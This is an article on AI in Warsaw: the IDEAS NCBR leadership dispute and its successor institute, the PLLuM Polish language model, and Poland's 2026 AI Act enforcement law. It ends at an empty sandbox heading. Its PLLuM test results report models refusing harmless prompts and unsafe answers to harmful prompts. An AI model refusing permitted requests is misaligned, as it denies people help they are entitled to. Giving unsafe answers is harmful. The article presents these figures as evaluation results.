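# AI in Warsaw: research institutes, the PLLuM language model, regulation and the safety community

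## Keeping AI researchers in Warsaw: the university, the companies and the IDEAS dispute

Warsaw, the capital of Poland, has most of the country's national institutions for artificial intelligence (AI). The city has a public institute that works mainly on AI, a state cybersecurity institute that leads work on Polish language models, the ministry that commissions those models and, since July 2026, a regulator. It also has the University of Warsaw, a cluster of start-ups and foreign engineering offices, and a small community concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

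A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions and draft documents. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how it behaves. The AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI, applies directly in Poland but needs a national authority to enforce it.

| Body | What it does |
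|---|---|
| National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR) | Funds research projects and companies with state and EU money |
| IDEAS Research Institute | Researches AI, under the ministers of digital affairs and defence |
| University of Warsaw | Teaches and researches |
| NASK | Researches networks, cybersecurity and AI; leads work on PLLuM, a family of Polish language models |
| Ministry of Digital Affairs | Commissions PLLuM and shares supervision of the IDEAS Research Institute |
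| AI Commission | Regulates: enforces the AI Act in Poland |

Two organisations have used the name IDEAS. IDEAS NCBR was a state-owned company that existed until December 2025. The IDEAS Research Institute is a separate public body, which the government founded after a dispute over who should run the company.

### Training people and losing them

Warsaw has more trouble keeping AI researchers than producing them. The University of Warsaw's 2024 publication list includes a paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, on methods for inferring the hidden structure of interacting systems. Spyridon Mouselinos and Henryk Michalewski, with Mateusz Malinowski, published work on how poorly language models reason about geometry. Przemysław Biecek and colleagues studied how much influence large technology companies have over the ideas in AI research.

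Two of the university's former students helped build one of those companies, OpenAI, the American laboratory behind ChatGPT. Wojciech Zaremba co-founded it in 2015, and Jakub Pachocki became its chief scientist in May 2024. After Warsaw, both took doctorates in the United States, Zaremba at New York University and Pachocki at Carnegie Mellon. A city that wants to keep such people has to compete for them when they are about 23, well before they are famous.

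It is harder to say how many leave. In Nauka w Polsce's interview *Prof. Pacholski* (2026), Leszek Pacholski, a computer scientist and former rector of the University of Wrocław, said that half of the best graduates of Poland's mathematics and physics classes work abroad, but he cited no survey. He described a wedding near Wrocław after which the groom's father hired a bus to the airport because most of the guests were flying home to London, California, Switzerland or Germany. This anecdote comes from another city, but the complaint is common. Money.pl's *Nie oddawajmy całego zysku z polskiego talentu innym* ("Let's not give all the profit from Polish talent to others", 2026) carried a researcher's appeal for institutions to match the ambitions of the country's best people.

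Lack of money explains only part of the problem. Polish spending on research and development rose from about 1 percent of GDP in 2015 to 1.56 percent in 2023, according to a Sobieski Institute report summarised in Poland Insight's *More Money, Modest Results*. The think tank still put Poland's innovation score at about 66 percent of the EU average, and complained of too many funding agencies under too many ministers. Pacholski's diagnosis is similar. He admires South Korea's state institute of science and technology because it could withstand political pressure and local cliques.

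Researchers themselves built some of what keeps them in Warsaw. The ML in PL Association grew out of a machine learning conference that University of Warsaw students organised in 2017. It now runs a yearly conference that brings foreign speakers to the city.

Local companies also attract researchers. ElevenLabs, which makes software that generates speech, raised money in February 2026 at a valuation of $11 billion. Its two founders went to school together in Warsaw but studied in Britain, and the company keeps part of its research and engineering staff in Warsaw. Nomagic builds robot arms that pick goods in warehouses. One of its founders, Marek Cygan, is also a professor at the University of Warsaw, an example of how a researcher can work in both industry and academia without leaving the city.

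The consultancy deepsense.ai builds AI systems for other businesses. Its spin-off neptune.ai made a tool that laboratories use to monitor model training, and OpenAI agreed to buy the company in December 2025. Google and Samsung run large engineering offices in the city, and the American data company Snowflake gained a Warsaw AI team when it bought the start-up Applica in 2022. These employers keep people in Warsaw, but decisions about what to research are often made elsewhere, and most of the profit often goes elsewhere too.

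### IDEAS NCBR, 2021–2024

The state responded by setting up its own company, IDEAS NCBR. The fullest account of it is NIK's *Organizacja oraz funkcjonowanie Narodowego Centrum Badań i Rozwoju, a także powołanych spółek* (2026), an audit of NCBR and its companies by Poland's supreme audit office. NCBR justified the new company by citing scattered AI skills and the risk of a brain drain. It also argued that its usual fixed-term grants would not let knowledge and experience build up in one place. The company was also supposed to become the national leader in bringing AI products to market, and this second purpose later caused trouble.

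Piotr Sankowski, who had proposed the centre, ran it from 2021. He is a professor at the University of Warsaw who works on graph algorithms. According to the Copernicus Festival's *Piotr Sankowski*, he is the first Pole to win four grants from the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of individual scientists. The company opened two research groups in 2021 and a third in 2022. By the end of 2023 it had four groups and seven smaller teams, working on subjects that included data privacy, computer vision, robotics, drones and forestry. IDEAS NCBR announced in April 2024 that a NATO science programme was supporting one of its projects, an AI tool to protect power grids.

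NIK's figures show how fast it grew:

| Year | Staff at year's end | Operating costs (million złoty) | Loss (million złoty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 2022 | 78 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| 2023 | 163 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| 2024 | 135 | 35.0 | 34.9 |

NCBR put a total of 85 million złoty into the company. The company produced about 130 scientific papers by the end of 2024 and brought in 7.6 million złoty, 87 percent of its target. Funders rejected 26 of its 47 applications for outside money, and those 26 accounted for nine-tenths of the sum it had requested. It had no commercial deployments of its research.

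### The competition and the walkout

The trouble at IDEAS NCBR began before anyone applied for Sankowski's job. In February 2024 the science minister, who was about to take over supervision of NCBR, asked it to avoid new spending, and NCBR passed the request to its companies. IDEAS NCBR put off work on deployments and stopped recruiting doctoral students. Sankowski's term ended in late June with no successor in place. A vice-president ran the company through the summer while the supervisory board looked for a new head, although TVP World dates Sankowski's replacement to June.

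The board opened the competition on 19 July. IDEAS NCBR (2024) named two candidates: Sankowski and Grzegorz Borowik, a professor at NASK who headed its department for AI in cybersecurity.

On 20 September NCBR's director received a warning that six leaders of the company's 11 groups and teams, and five of the eight members of its scientific council, saw no way to go on working there if the other candidate won. The director later pointed out to NIK that the warning had come as an unsigned Word file with untidy scans of emails. NIK replied that the emails bore the researchers' addresses and that NCBR could have checked with them before the vote. Three days after the warning, the chairman of the supervisory board resigned. On 25 September the remaining members chose Borowik, who started on 1 October.

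Every research leader resigned between 2 October 2024 and 28 February 2025, as the researchers had said they would. The members of the scientific council also left, though NCBR had already let the council's term lapse in July. The research staff shrank from 120 at the end of 2023 to 54 in March 2025. AI researchers wrote to the prime minister to ask for an explanation, and the Sobieski Institute's board backed them in *Zarząd IS popiera petycję*.

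The government gave way within days, though it did not reverse the appointment. On 3 October the digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, and the science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, promised a new institute led by Sankowski. TVP World quoted Gawkowski as saying, "Today, we are working to calm the situation". The promise probably unsettled the old company, since anyone thinking of leaving now had somewhere to go. NIK asked whether the promise explained why NCBR had done so little to keep its researchers. The director answered only that the company had hoped to work with Sankowski again and had invited the leaders to a meeting in November.

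Under Borowik, IDEAS NCBR adopted a commercialisation strategy in December 2024 and in March 2025 set up a team to prepare a merger with Akces NCBR, a sister company that supports start-ups. Borowik was dismissed less than eight months after he started, and the chair of the supervisory board took over his duties on 27 May 2025. IDEAS NCBR's *Who are we?* records that Akces NCBR absorbed the company and all its assets on 12 December 2025, and denies any link with the new institute.

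### Testing the two sides' arguments

The science ministry defended the procedure as competitive and transparent, and a deputy minister added that the company had lost 28 million złoty in 2023 with minimal revenue.

The procedure was competitive in that the board advertised the post and two people applied, but it is harder to accept that it was transparent. NIK found that the board's record of the competition contained no assessment of the candidates, no points and no ranking, although NCBR's own rules required an assessment. Nobody minuted or recorded the interviews. The questions also did not cover whether a candidate could keep the research leaders, which turned out to matter most. NCBR's director answered that each board member had scored the candidates individually and that one candidate had won the necessary majority. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

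The argument based on the loss is even weaker, because NCBR had designed the company to need constant funding. Its July 2023 plan assumed yearly losses between 40 and 81 million złoty up to 2028, so a loss of 28 or 29 million was smaller than the owner expected.

The researchers replied that the purpose of long-term research is not to earn a profit. The director of NCBR, the agency that had let Sankowski go, later made a similar argument to the auditors, saying that the company had concentrated on basic research, which takes 20 to 25 years to reach the market. NIK did not accept this. Under the founding act, the company's tasks included applied research and commercialisation. The original 2020 plan assigned only a fifth of the groups to basic research and included a target of 25 documented cases of impact on the Polish economy within five years. The 2023 revision removed that target. Only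 two of its 26 targets concerned commercial results, and the company could have met the other 24 without putting any invention to use.

So the researchers were right about profit, but the ministry would have had a better argument if it had said that a company losing money as planned should still deliver some working products to its owner. That criticism applies mainly to NCBR, which approved the 2023 targets, and does little to justify replacing the president. Under the new president, the company lost the people whose work it was supposed to sell.

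### What the legal form changes

IDEAS NCBR was a limited company owned entirely by NCBR. NCBR chose the supervisory board, the board chose the president, and from May 2024 either NCBR or the board could dismiss him. The science minister appointed NCBR's director, so a minister could indirectly influence who ran IDEAS NCBR and still describe the choice as the board's decision. NCBR's leadership was also unstable, with six directors and six acting directors between 2014 and 2024. Only one of the nine competitions for director in that period followed the normal end of a term.

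A research institute has no shareholder and no supervisory board of that kind. Under the 2010 act on research institutes, the supervising minister appoints and dismisses the director. This makes responsibility easier to trace, but ties the director more closely to politics than before. In a reply to members of parliament, the digital ministry's secretary of state confirmed that the director takes all decisions about the institute, but added that the supervising minister can order it to take on a task outside its plan (Standerski, 2025). The ministry that orders such work owns the results and decides whether anyone else may see them.

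The new legal form does settle the old dispute about purpose. The Polish cabinet founded the institute on 25 February 2025 in its *Rozporządzenie w sprawie utworzenia Instytutu Badawczego IDEAS* (2025), which lists scientific work and the development of researchers first. Practical use comes further down, along with research for military cybersecurity and national defence, so failing to run a business is no longer a reason to criticise the director. But the institute is no safer than the company was by Pacholski's standard of independence from day-to-day politics, because it depends on two ministers' continued goodwill towards Sankowski.

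### The IDEAS Research Institute

Wieczorek had wanted the institute to open on 1 January 2025, but it entered the court register on 15 April. The digital minister supervises its civilian research, and the defence minister supervises its military work. At the launch, Polskie Radio listed machine vision, computer graphics and language processing among the institute's fields, with uses in defence, public administration and city planning.

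The successor to IDEAS NCBR started with 20 million złoty, rent-free offices in the digital ministry's building and some equipment. IDEAS NCBR had spent 35 million złoty in 2024 alone. In December 2025 the science ministry granted the new institute a further 1.39 million złoty (Ministerstwo Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego, 2025). PIIT (2025), the chamber of the Polish IT industry, noted in its comments on the draft regulation that the institute would rely on central public funds and EU programmes, whereas WIB AI, another proposed body, would also draw on private money.

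The institute has to hire its scientists through open competitions. A 2026 change to its statute by Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, the digital ministry, gives employees ten seats on its scientific council, most of them for senior researchers. In July 2025, 11 weeks after opening, the institute had plans for 2025 and 2026 but no long-term strategy, and Standerski could point to agreed goals only for the first year. This is normal for a new organisation, but NIK criticised the old one for having vague goals.

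The institute did inherit the company's role in ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. IDEAS NCBR had initiated the network's local branch, ELLIS Unit Warsaw, which is now based at the institute. The University of Warsaw and the Warsaw University of Technology have co-hosted the unit since December 2025, which makes it less exposed to a dispute at any one host.

The network grew into a larger project in November 2026, when the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, a group of research centres led by the University of Copenhagen, won a European Commission competition to pilot a "virtual institute" for AI research. Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026) lists Oxford, Cambridge and the Swiss federal institutes in Zurich and Lausanne among the partners. The IDEAS Research Institute is the only Polish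 partner.

The Commission has set aside a modest 17 million euros over five years. If the 33 partners shared it equally, each would receive about 103,000 euros a year, or some 440,000 złoty at the exchange rate of late 2024. That is around 2 percent of the institute's initial funding and would pay for a few researchers at most. Tomasz Trzciński, who directs both ELLIS Unit Warsaw and the institute's research, stressed access to shared European funding and to the best scientists in the network. The laboratory is due to start work on 1 January 2027, once the partners have signed the grant agreement.

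## Building a Polish language model and putting it to use in public offices

In 2024, while researchers and officials were fighting over IDEAS NCBR, four other Warsaw institutes were helping to build a language model for the Polish state. The idea came from Wrocław University of Science and Technology, where researchers tested ChatGPT on 25 language tasks soon after OpenAI released it in late 2022. They found its Polish uneven and its knowledge of Polish history and culture shallow, according to *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), the developers' own paper on the project.

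### The consortium and its money

The university and five other institutions formed the PLLuM consortium on 29 November 2023, according to OPI PIB's *The launch of the first Polish open large language model*. The Ministry of Digital Affairs paid for the work and owns the results. The ministry presented the first 18 models on 24 February 2025. On the same day, NASK's *Polish language model PLLuM is available* (2025) announced the next stage, in which NASK took over as leader, two members joined, and the consortium became HIVE AI.

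| Member | City | Part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrocław University of Science and Technology | Wrocław | Led PLLuM and supplied computing power |
| NASK | Warsaw | Worked on safety and commissioned the copyright analysis; leads HIVE AI |
| National Information Processing Institute (OPI PIB) | Warsaw | Built tests of Polish culture and of answering from official documents |
| Institute of Computer Science, Polish Academy of Sciences | Warsaw | Its researchers co-wrote a set of Polish questions that became training data |
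| Institute of Slavic Studies, Polish Academy of Sciences | Warsaw | Contributed translations between Polish and neighbouring languages |
| University of Łódź | Łódź | Led the account of the instruction data; its Piotr Pęzik manages HIVE AI's operations |
| Centre for Information Technology | Warsaw | Joined in 2025 to put the models into government systems |
| Cyfronet | Kraków | Joined in 2025 to supply computing power |

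Five of the eight members are in Warsaw, but the first models were at least as much Wrocław's achievement.

The ministry had spent 14.5 million złoty by the launch, according to OPI PIB's *PLLuM*. The HIVE AI grant is 18,983,055 złoty and, according to NASK's *Supporting Public Administration*, pays for collecting text, training models, testing their safety and running pilots in public offices. The two sums total about 33.5 million złoty, slightly less than IDEAS NCBR's operating costs for 2024 alone.

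### Why the consortium adapted foreign models

In 2023 the consortium's founders argued that models trained on little Polish and only adjusted to the language afterwards had proved unsuitable for most commercial uses. The consortium eventually adapted foreign models itself, though with a great deal of added Polish text, after its own experiment showed that the alternative was worse.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After removing duplicates and damaged text, the team had about 140 billion tokens of Polish, which they used to train a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from scratch. The model had a vocabulary made for Polish and needed an average of 2.19 tokens per Polish word. A model of the same design from the French company Mistral needed 3.14, which makes it slower and more expensive to run on Polish text.

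The home-grown model wrote grammatical Polish, but it often invented facts and did much worse on tests than other models of its size. Kocoń and colleagues blame too little training text, since developers train the leading models on trillions of tokens.

The team therefore continued training existing models on Polish text. It chose Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Mistral models, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. It also tried adding Polish tokens to Llama's vocabulary, which made the model more efficient in Polish. But the team trained the extended versions on only 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, and they did worse on tests than models with the original vocabulary trained on all the text. The team had no time to repeat the trial with the full collection.

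### How copyright split the data

According to the legal analysis NASK commissioned, Polish law lets research institutions copy published works for research, but not for training a model that anyone can use. The consortium therefore trained some models on all its data and released them for non-commercial use only. It trained the others on text that was out of copyright, openly licensed or covered by an agreement with the owner, and approached more than 50 publishers and other organisations for such agreements. Businesses can use these models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence or Meta's Llama licence.

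It is unclear how much text the second group received. The paper gives 5, 8 and 30 billion tokens in different places. Szymon Łukasik, who directs NASK's AI safety research centre, put it at about 30 billion in *NASK*, a 2025 interview with Science in Poland. Depending on the figure, the commercially usable models received between 4 and 21 percent of the Polish text.

This seems to have reduced performance only slightly. In the consortium's own ranking across 59 tasks, the 12-billion-parameter model for general use scored 0.656 and its non-commercial counterpart scored 0.659. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the general-use model had a final round of training on selected high-quality text, which raised scores a lot elsewhere.

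The legal care also covers only the text added in Poland, because the consortium had no control over what Meta and Mistral had used before.

### Instructions, preferences and a filter

A model trained only to continue text is a poor assistant, so the team then fine-tuned it on 77,574 examples of requests and good answers. People wrote or adapted 38,106 of them. The team converted another 33,789 from existing language datasets and generated only 5,679 with other models, because it worried about copying their biases and mistakes. Pęzik repeated this objection to mass copying from other models when the consortium updated its 12-billion-parameter models in July 2025. The update also made answers less wordy, according to the University of Lodz's *PLLuM Shows No Signs of Slowing Down* (2025).

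The team then trained the model on human preferences. Annotators usually saw four answers to the same prompt and ranked them, mainly by correctness and helpfulness. Each ranking gave several pairs of a better and a worse answer, and by October 2024 the team had 57,374 pairs. Only trained staff at NASK handled prompts about hate speech and other distressing subjects. Training made the model more likely to produce the better answer in each pair and less likely to produce the worse one. Preferences collected in Polish worked best on their own, since adding English data led to unnatural phrasing.

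The last layer is a filter called Guard, which sits between the user and the model. It checks questions and answers using lists of banned expressions and three small models that detect harmful, erotic and aggressive text. It also replaces names, addresses and identity numbers with placeholders. If a finished answer fails the check, Guard sends it back to the model for rewriting and checks it again. If the answer is already appearing on the screen, Guard cuts it off and shows a refusal. In a test with 1,600 items, Guard was correct 94 percent of the time.

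### What the tests found

The table gives some of Kocoń and colleagues' results for the first generation of models. The first two rows cover tasks in which a model had to answer questions using official documents it was given.

| Test | PLLuM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, scored by fixed rules (out of 100) | 8B: 85.8; 70B: 89.7 | Llama 3.1 8B: 65.7; Llama 3.1 70B: 81.7 |
| 110 other questions, scored by a language model (out of 100) | 70B: 87.6 | Llama 3.1 70B: 90.3; Bielik 2.2: 85.5 |
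| Factual accuracy: share of answers at least as good as a reference answer | 12B: 76% | Bielik 2.3: 88% |
| Harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer | 12B: 1.0% | Mistral Nemo: 21.9% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 12B: 3.3% | Mistral Nemo: 0.6% |

(8B means 8 billion parameters, and so on. Bielik is another Polish family of models.)

On the first test, the 70-billion-parameter model also came close to the best commercial systems of spring 2025, but their makers have long since replaced them. The comparison with Llama is more useful because it shows how much the Polish training added to the base model, which was 20 points for the small model.

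The benefit is doubtful for the large model, since the original Llama did better on the second set of questions. The developers explain that Llama copied a lot of text from the documents, which raised its marks for completeness. This explains only part of the result, because Llama also scored slightly higher for correctness, at 95.0 against 93.7.

Bielik's lead on factual accuracy is the other weak result, though the exact size of that lead is uncertain because the judge was a language model that agreed with human judges about facts in only 78 percent of cases.

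The safety results depend heavily on which version an office downloads. The 1 percent figure is for the "chat" version, which had the preference training. The "instruct" version of the same model, also public, gave unsafe answers to 78 percent of the harmful prompts, far more than the Mistral model it came from. The 70-billion-parameter model that did well with official documents was also an instruct version, and it gave unsafe answers to 71 percent. An office that picked it for its accuracy would have needed Guard or another filter in front of it.

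Making the models safer also made them refuse more often. The safer 12-billion-parameter model refused 3.3 percent of harmless prompts, and the one based on Mixtral refused 8.7 percent. Those prompts were about sensitive subjects, so the rate for ordinary questions about passports is probably lower.

### The 2026 models and how an office might choose

The consortium's 2026 release has 11 openly licensed models in four sizes. According to the Institute of Slavic Studies PAS's *Launch of the New PLLuM Language Models*, the models can draft more than 20 types of official document and rewrite legal language in plainer words. The developers used conversations from the public PLLuM chat to make the answers safer and more precise.

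| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits per parameter | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | Fine-tuning for a single task |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | Everyday services, such as answering from documents |
| 12 billion | 24 GB | The same |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | Complex tasks without further fine-tuning |

If a town hall wants an assistant that answers residents' questions from its own published documents, the hardware it needs depends on the size of the model. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model takes up about 24 GB of memory and a 70-billion-parameter model about 140 GB. The computer also needs working memory for the questions and documents, especially when many people use the assistant at once. The 12-billion-parameter model can run on a single graphics card with 32 or 48 GB. The 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two 80 GB data-centre cards,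 unless the office compresses it and accepts some loss of accuracy.

In the first test above, the model with 70 billion parameters scored about four points higher than the one with 8 billion but needed almost nine times the memory. Those scores come from the older models, but they suggest that the town hall should start with 8 or 12 billion parameters and spend the savings on keeping its documents up to date.

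### From the mObywatel app to the Prime Minister's Chancellery

The consortium's prototype for public offices answers questions using 1,943 government web pages, split into 8,880 passages. For each question, a search program picks five passages, and the model must answer from those alone and cite them, or say that it found no answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented answers less likely. But the search found a right passage for only about 95 percent of test questions. For the other 5 percent, the best the model could do was say that it found no answer.

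The best-known use is the assistant in mObywatel, the government's app for digital identity documents and public services. It has been available since version 4.70.0 of the app, according to Dobreprogramy's *Asystent AI w mObywatelu* (2026). By August 2026 it had handled more than 1.17 million messages in 730,000 conversations, mostly about identity cards, passports and vehicle registration, as Tokarz reported in *KPRM i Senat wkraczają w świat algorytmów* (2026). That is about 1.6 messages per conversation, so many people evidently asked one question and left. The usage figures don't show whether they had their answer or gave up.

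Local governments use PLLuM too. Gdynia uses it to search its public information bulletin, Łódź uses it to analyse internal documents, and Poznań is testing it in the city's contact centre. Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników* (2026) also lists the regional government of Lubuskie and the town of Międzyzdroje, which uses the model to extract data from documents. Nobody knows the total number of users, because anyone can download the models without telling the developers.

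The digital ministry has been testing a more ambitious assistant for civil servants since July 2026. It finds the legal basis for a decision, compares and summarises documents, and removes personal data from them. By the end of the year it should also draft routine letters. Tokarz reported in August that tests had just begun at the Prime Minister's Chancellery, the Senate and the office of the General Counsel, which represents the state in legal disputes. That report was premature for at least the General Counsel's office, which NASK was still promising access within weeks in late September, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Asystent AI pomoże urzędnikom w prawie* (2026).

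The legal function is the hardest part. Dariusz Standerski, the deputy digital minister, said that testers enter a legal problem, receive two or three draft answers and choose the one closest to the law. This helps the developers improve the assistant, but it does not measure how often even the best draft is wrong. When Rzeczpospolita asked NASK for the share of correct answers and the most common errors, NASK described how it measures quality but gave no percentage.

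The tool for removing personal data was known to delete every date, even the date on which an office had issued a document. NASK says its September version is much better at distinguishing dates that are personal data from those that are not.

Standerski's safeguard is that the official who signs a document remains responsible for it. That is legally correct, but it works only if officials really check the drafts, and checking a fluent text full of citations can take almost as long as writing it. In August the ministry was still planning its guidelines on how to check drafts.

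Standerski also expected slow progress in the courts because many court files are still on paper. He wanted courts to use AI for transcripts and removing personal data, not for judging cases. Two months later, the ministry and the Supreme Administrative Court signed a letter of intent to pilot what Dobreprogramy's *PLLuM w NSA* (2026) describes as an assistant for judges.

The next planned step is a model that can read images, so that a citizen could photograph an official letter and get a plain explanation. NASK has assembled 30 million training images and a test set of 1,117 photographs and 2,366 questions about Polish life. In September its director, Radosław Nielek, said the work was almost finished and that he expected a release before the end of 2026, according to Forsal.pl's *PLLuM zyska wzrok jeszcze w tym roku* (2026).

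### Does Poland need its own models?

In Rotkiewicz's *Po co Polsce własny model AI?* (2026), the interviewer asked Marek Magryś, the director of Cyfronet, why Poland should build its own models when American and Chinese systems already converse very well in Polish and give better answers. Magryś compared the Polish models to forklifts and the American ones to container ships. He said that neither Poland nor Europe has the money for the largest models, but that smaller ones can do particular jobs, and a company or office can run them on its own servers instead of losing control of its data by sending it to the cloud. Magryś has an interest in the matter, since Cyfronet supplies computing power for both Polish model families.

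An office that handles tax files or court papers has a strong reason to run its language model on a private server. It could run an open model from any country there, including the original Llama or Mistral, so the case for a Polish model depends on whether it does Polish office work better.

PLLuM also gives Poland only partial independence from foreign AI companies. Once an office has downloaded the model, no foreign company can switch it off or raise its price, as it could with a rented service. But the first PLLuM models were built on American and French ones, and the failed attempt to train a model from scratch suggests that the consortium will keep needing foreign models to build on. Poland has gained a team that can adapt those models and test the results, and such a team would be hard to hire quickly in a crisis.

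To test local knowledge, the developers asked four models to write ten school-leaving exam essays each. PLLuM's essays had 16 references to Polish culture, Bielik's had three and GPT-4's had none. However, GPT-4 made fewer than half as many errors as PLLuM. Ten essays per model is a small sample, and GPT-4 is now very old.

The results of a newer test, which Wilkowski describes in *Benchmark PUMA* (2026), suggest the opposite. The test has 900 tasks on Polish history, culture and daily life, using text, sound and images. The leading international models did fairly well, but the Polish ones could attempt only some categories and did poorly even in those. Wilkowski concludes that adjusting a model to Polish culture is not enough, and suggests building specialised models for administration, research and heritage instead of general ones.

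PLLuM's results fit this advice quite well, since its clearest gain came from a small model answering questions about official procedures. The ministry has a good case for funding that kind of work, but a much weaker one for funding a general Polish chatbot.

Poland has a second family of language models, Bielik, which the SpeakLeash foundation builds with Cyfronet in Kraków. Its latest version, from November 2026, has 11 billion parameters, covers 56 languages and lets users switch step-by-step reasoning on or off, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland's Bielik announces new 11B AI model* (2026). It can also use outside tools and plan a series of actions, and a Bielik with more than 100 billion parameters is in progress, according to eGospodarka.pl's *Bielik 3.1*. PLLuM's published comparisons used much older versions of Bielik, so they are weak evidence of which is better now.

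At the 2025 launch, OPI PIB presented PLLuM and Bielik as partners that could share data and improve each other's training. PLLuM's strengths are the state's documents and a route into its offices, while Bielik's is an independent developer that can set its own priorities. Some rivalry is probably healthy, but it is harder to justify in the work on images. In July 2026 Bielik's developers asked the public for a million photographs to teach their model about Polish culture, as Tokarz reported in *Polacy tworzą własną sztuczną inteligencję* (2026), while NASK was preparing its own collection for much the same purpose.

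## Enforcing the AI Act and countering deepfakes

The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which pays for PLLuM, also wrote the law under which Poland supervises AI. The AI Act sets the same rules for the whole EU, including what counts as an AI system and which uses are illegal. Each member state must set up an authority to watch the market, another to approve the bodies that certify AI products, a procedure for fines, and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems with the regulator's guidance. The European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, so the Polish regulator deals mainly with companies and offices that use these models or build them into products.

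The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and Poland was about a year late. The ministry already had a draft of the Polish act in early 2025. PIIT's *Konsultacje publiczne Tabela uwag projekt ustawy o SSI* (2025) collects complaints that companies could not tell whether the draft's procedures would apply unchanged to duties starting in 2026 and 2027. The final Polish act has one procedure for all infringements.

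### From the Sejm vote to entry into force

TVP Info's *Powstanie nowy organ nadzoru nad AI* summed up the ministry's bill as citizen complaints, compulsory inspections and severe fines. Gawkowski, the digital minister, presented it more as industrial policy. He told the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, that Poland wanted to be an architect, not a tenant paying rent for foreign technology. The Sejm passed the bill on 11 June 2026 by 421 votes to three, with 18 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026).

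The upper house passed 25 amendments on 25 June (Senat, 2026). One gave the chamber a month to consent to the choice of the regulator's head, after which silence would count as consent. A Sejm committee considered the amendments on 2 July (Sejm, *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii*, 2026), and the act is dated 3 July. President Karol Nawrocki announced on 24 July that he had signed it.

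The official text, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), appeared on 27 July. Most of it took effect on 11 August, but the chapters on inspections, complaints and fines followed only on 28 October. By then some of the AI Act's duties had applied for well over a year:

| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including one on reading employees' emotions |
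| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on "undressing" apps and on tools that create images of child sexual abuse |

The EU has postponed the heaviest duties, which apply to high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applications. Standerski, the deputy digital minister, has argued that nobody can expect companies to comply fully with complicated duties while the European Commission has yet to issue guidelines.

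### The AI Commission and its powers

The new regulator, the AI Commission, has seven members. The Sejm appoints the chair for a five-year term with the Senate's consent, and nobody can serve more than two terms. The chair appoints two deputies after an open competition. The heads of the competition and telecoms offices, the financial supervision authority and the broadcasting council name one member each. These four members are not paid for the work, but together they can outvote the chair and deputies. The data protection office has no seat, but it advises on sandboxes and helps select the deputies.

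The AI Commission can demand documents, emails and access to computer systems, issue warnings, order a company to correct an infringement and take a dangerous system off the market. It has no authority over national defence or the intelligence services. Scientific research is also exempt until it involves tests in real-world conditions, so the exemption covers much of the IDEAS Research Institute's work.

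For the size of fines, the Polish act refers to the AI Act, whose Article 99 sets these maximums:

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties, including transparency | €15 million or 3 percent |
| Giving the authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1 percent |

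The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies.

A company that stops the infringement and discloses everything about it can reach a settlement that cuts its fine by 20 to 70 percent, or by 30 to 90 percent if it reported itself. No settlement is possible if the infringement led to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A violation of fundamental rights, such as discrimination in hiring, does not prevent a settlement.

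A company that has been fined can have the fine reduced by up to half if it complies with an earlier warning within three months. The right-wing party Konfederacja wanted to raise the maximum reduction to 90 percent, but a Sejm committee advised against it.

The act caps state spending on the new system at 9.3 million złoty in 2026 and 23.74 million in 2027. From 2028 the cap rises by about 3 percent a year, so spending cannot grow much even if the number of AI systems multiplies. If costs threaten to exceed the cap, the chair has to cut them.

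### How a citizen complains

Suppose a call-centre worker suspects that her employer uses software to judge her mood from her voice. The AI Act bans this except for medical or safety reasons. She can complain to the AI Commission without a lawyer, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. She files the complaint online, or on paper if she cannot do so online. She has to name or describe the system, set out the facts and explain why she thinks it breaks the law. She adds the employer's name and address if she can.
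2. The AI Commission examines the complaint and may consult other authorities. The act sets no deadline for this stage.
3. If it finds a possible infringement, it opens proceedings against the employer, which may last up to six months.
4. During the proceedings it can warn the employer and list what to change, for example by blocking access to the software. The employer has 21 days to report back. If it ignores the warning, the AI Commission can publish that fact.
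5. If it confirms the infringement and there is no settlement, it orders the employer to remedy the effects within 14 days, and it can also impose a fine.
6. The employer has a month to appeal to the competition and consumer protection court in Warsaw. An appeal suspends the fine.

Proceedings are faster when a system directly threatens life, health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Commission has seven days to complete them and can order the operator to stop using the system at once. Ignoring such an order is an offence.

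A worker can complain, but she is not a party to the proceedings against her employer or to the new court procedure, which is between the employer and the AI Commission. She therefore cannot appeal under the act if the regulator decides that nothing is wrong. Fines go to the state budget, so unless the employer promises to repair the damage as part of a settlement, she would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

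### How a company enters a sandbox

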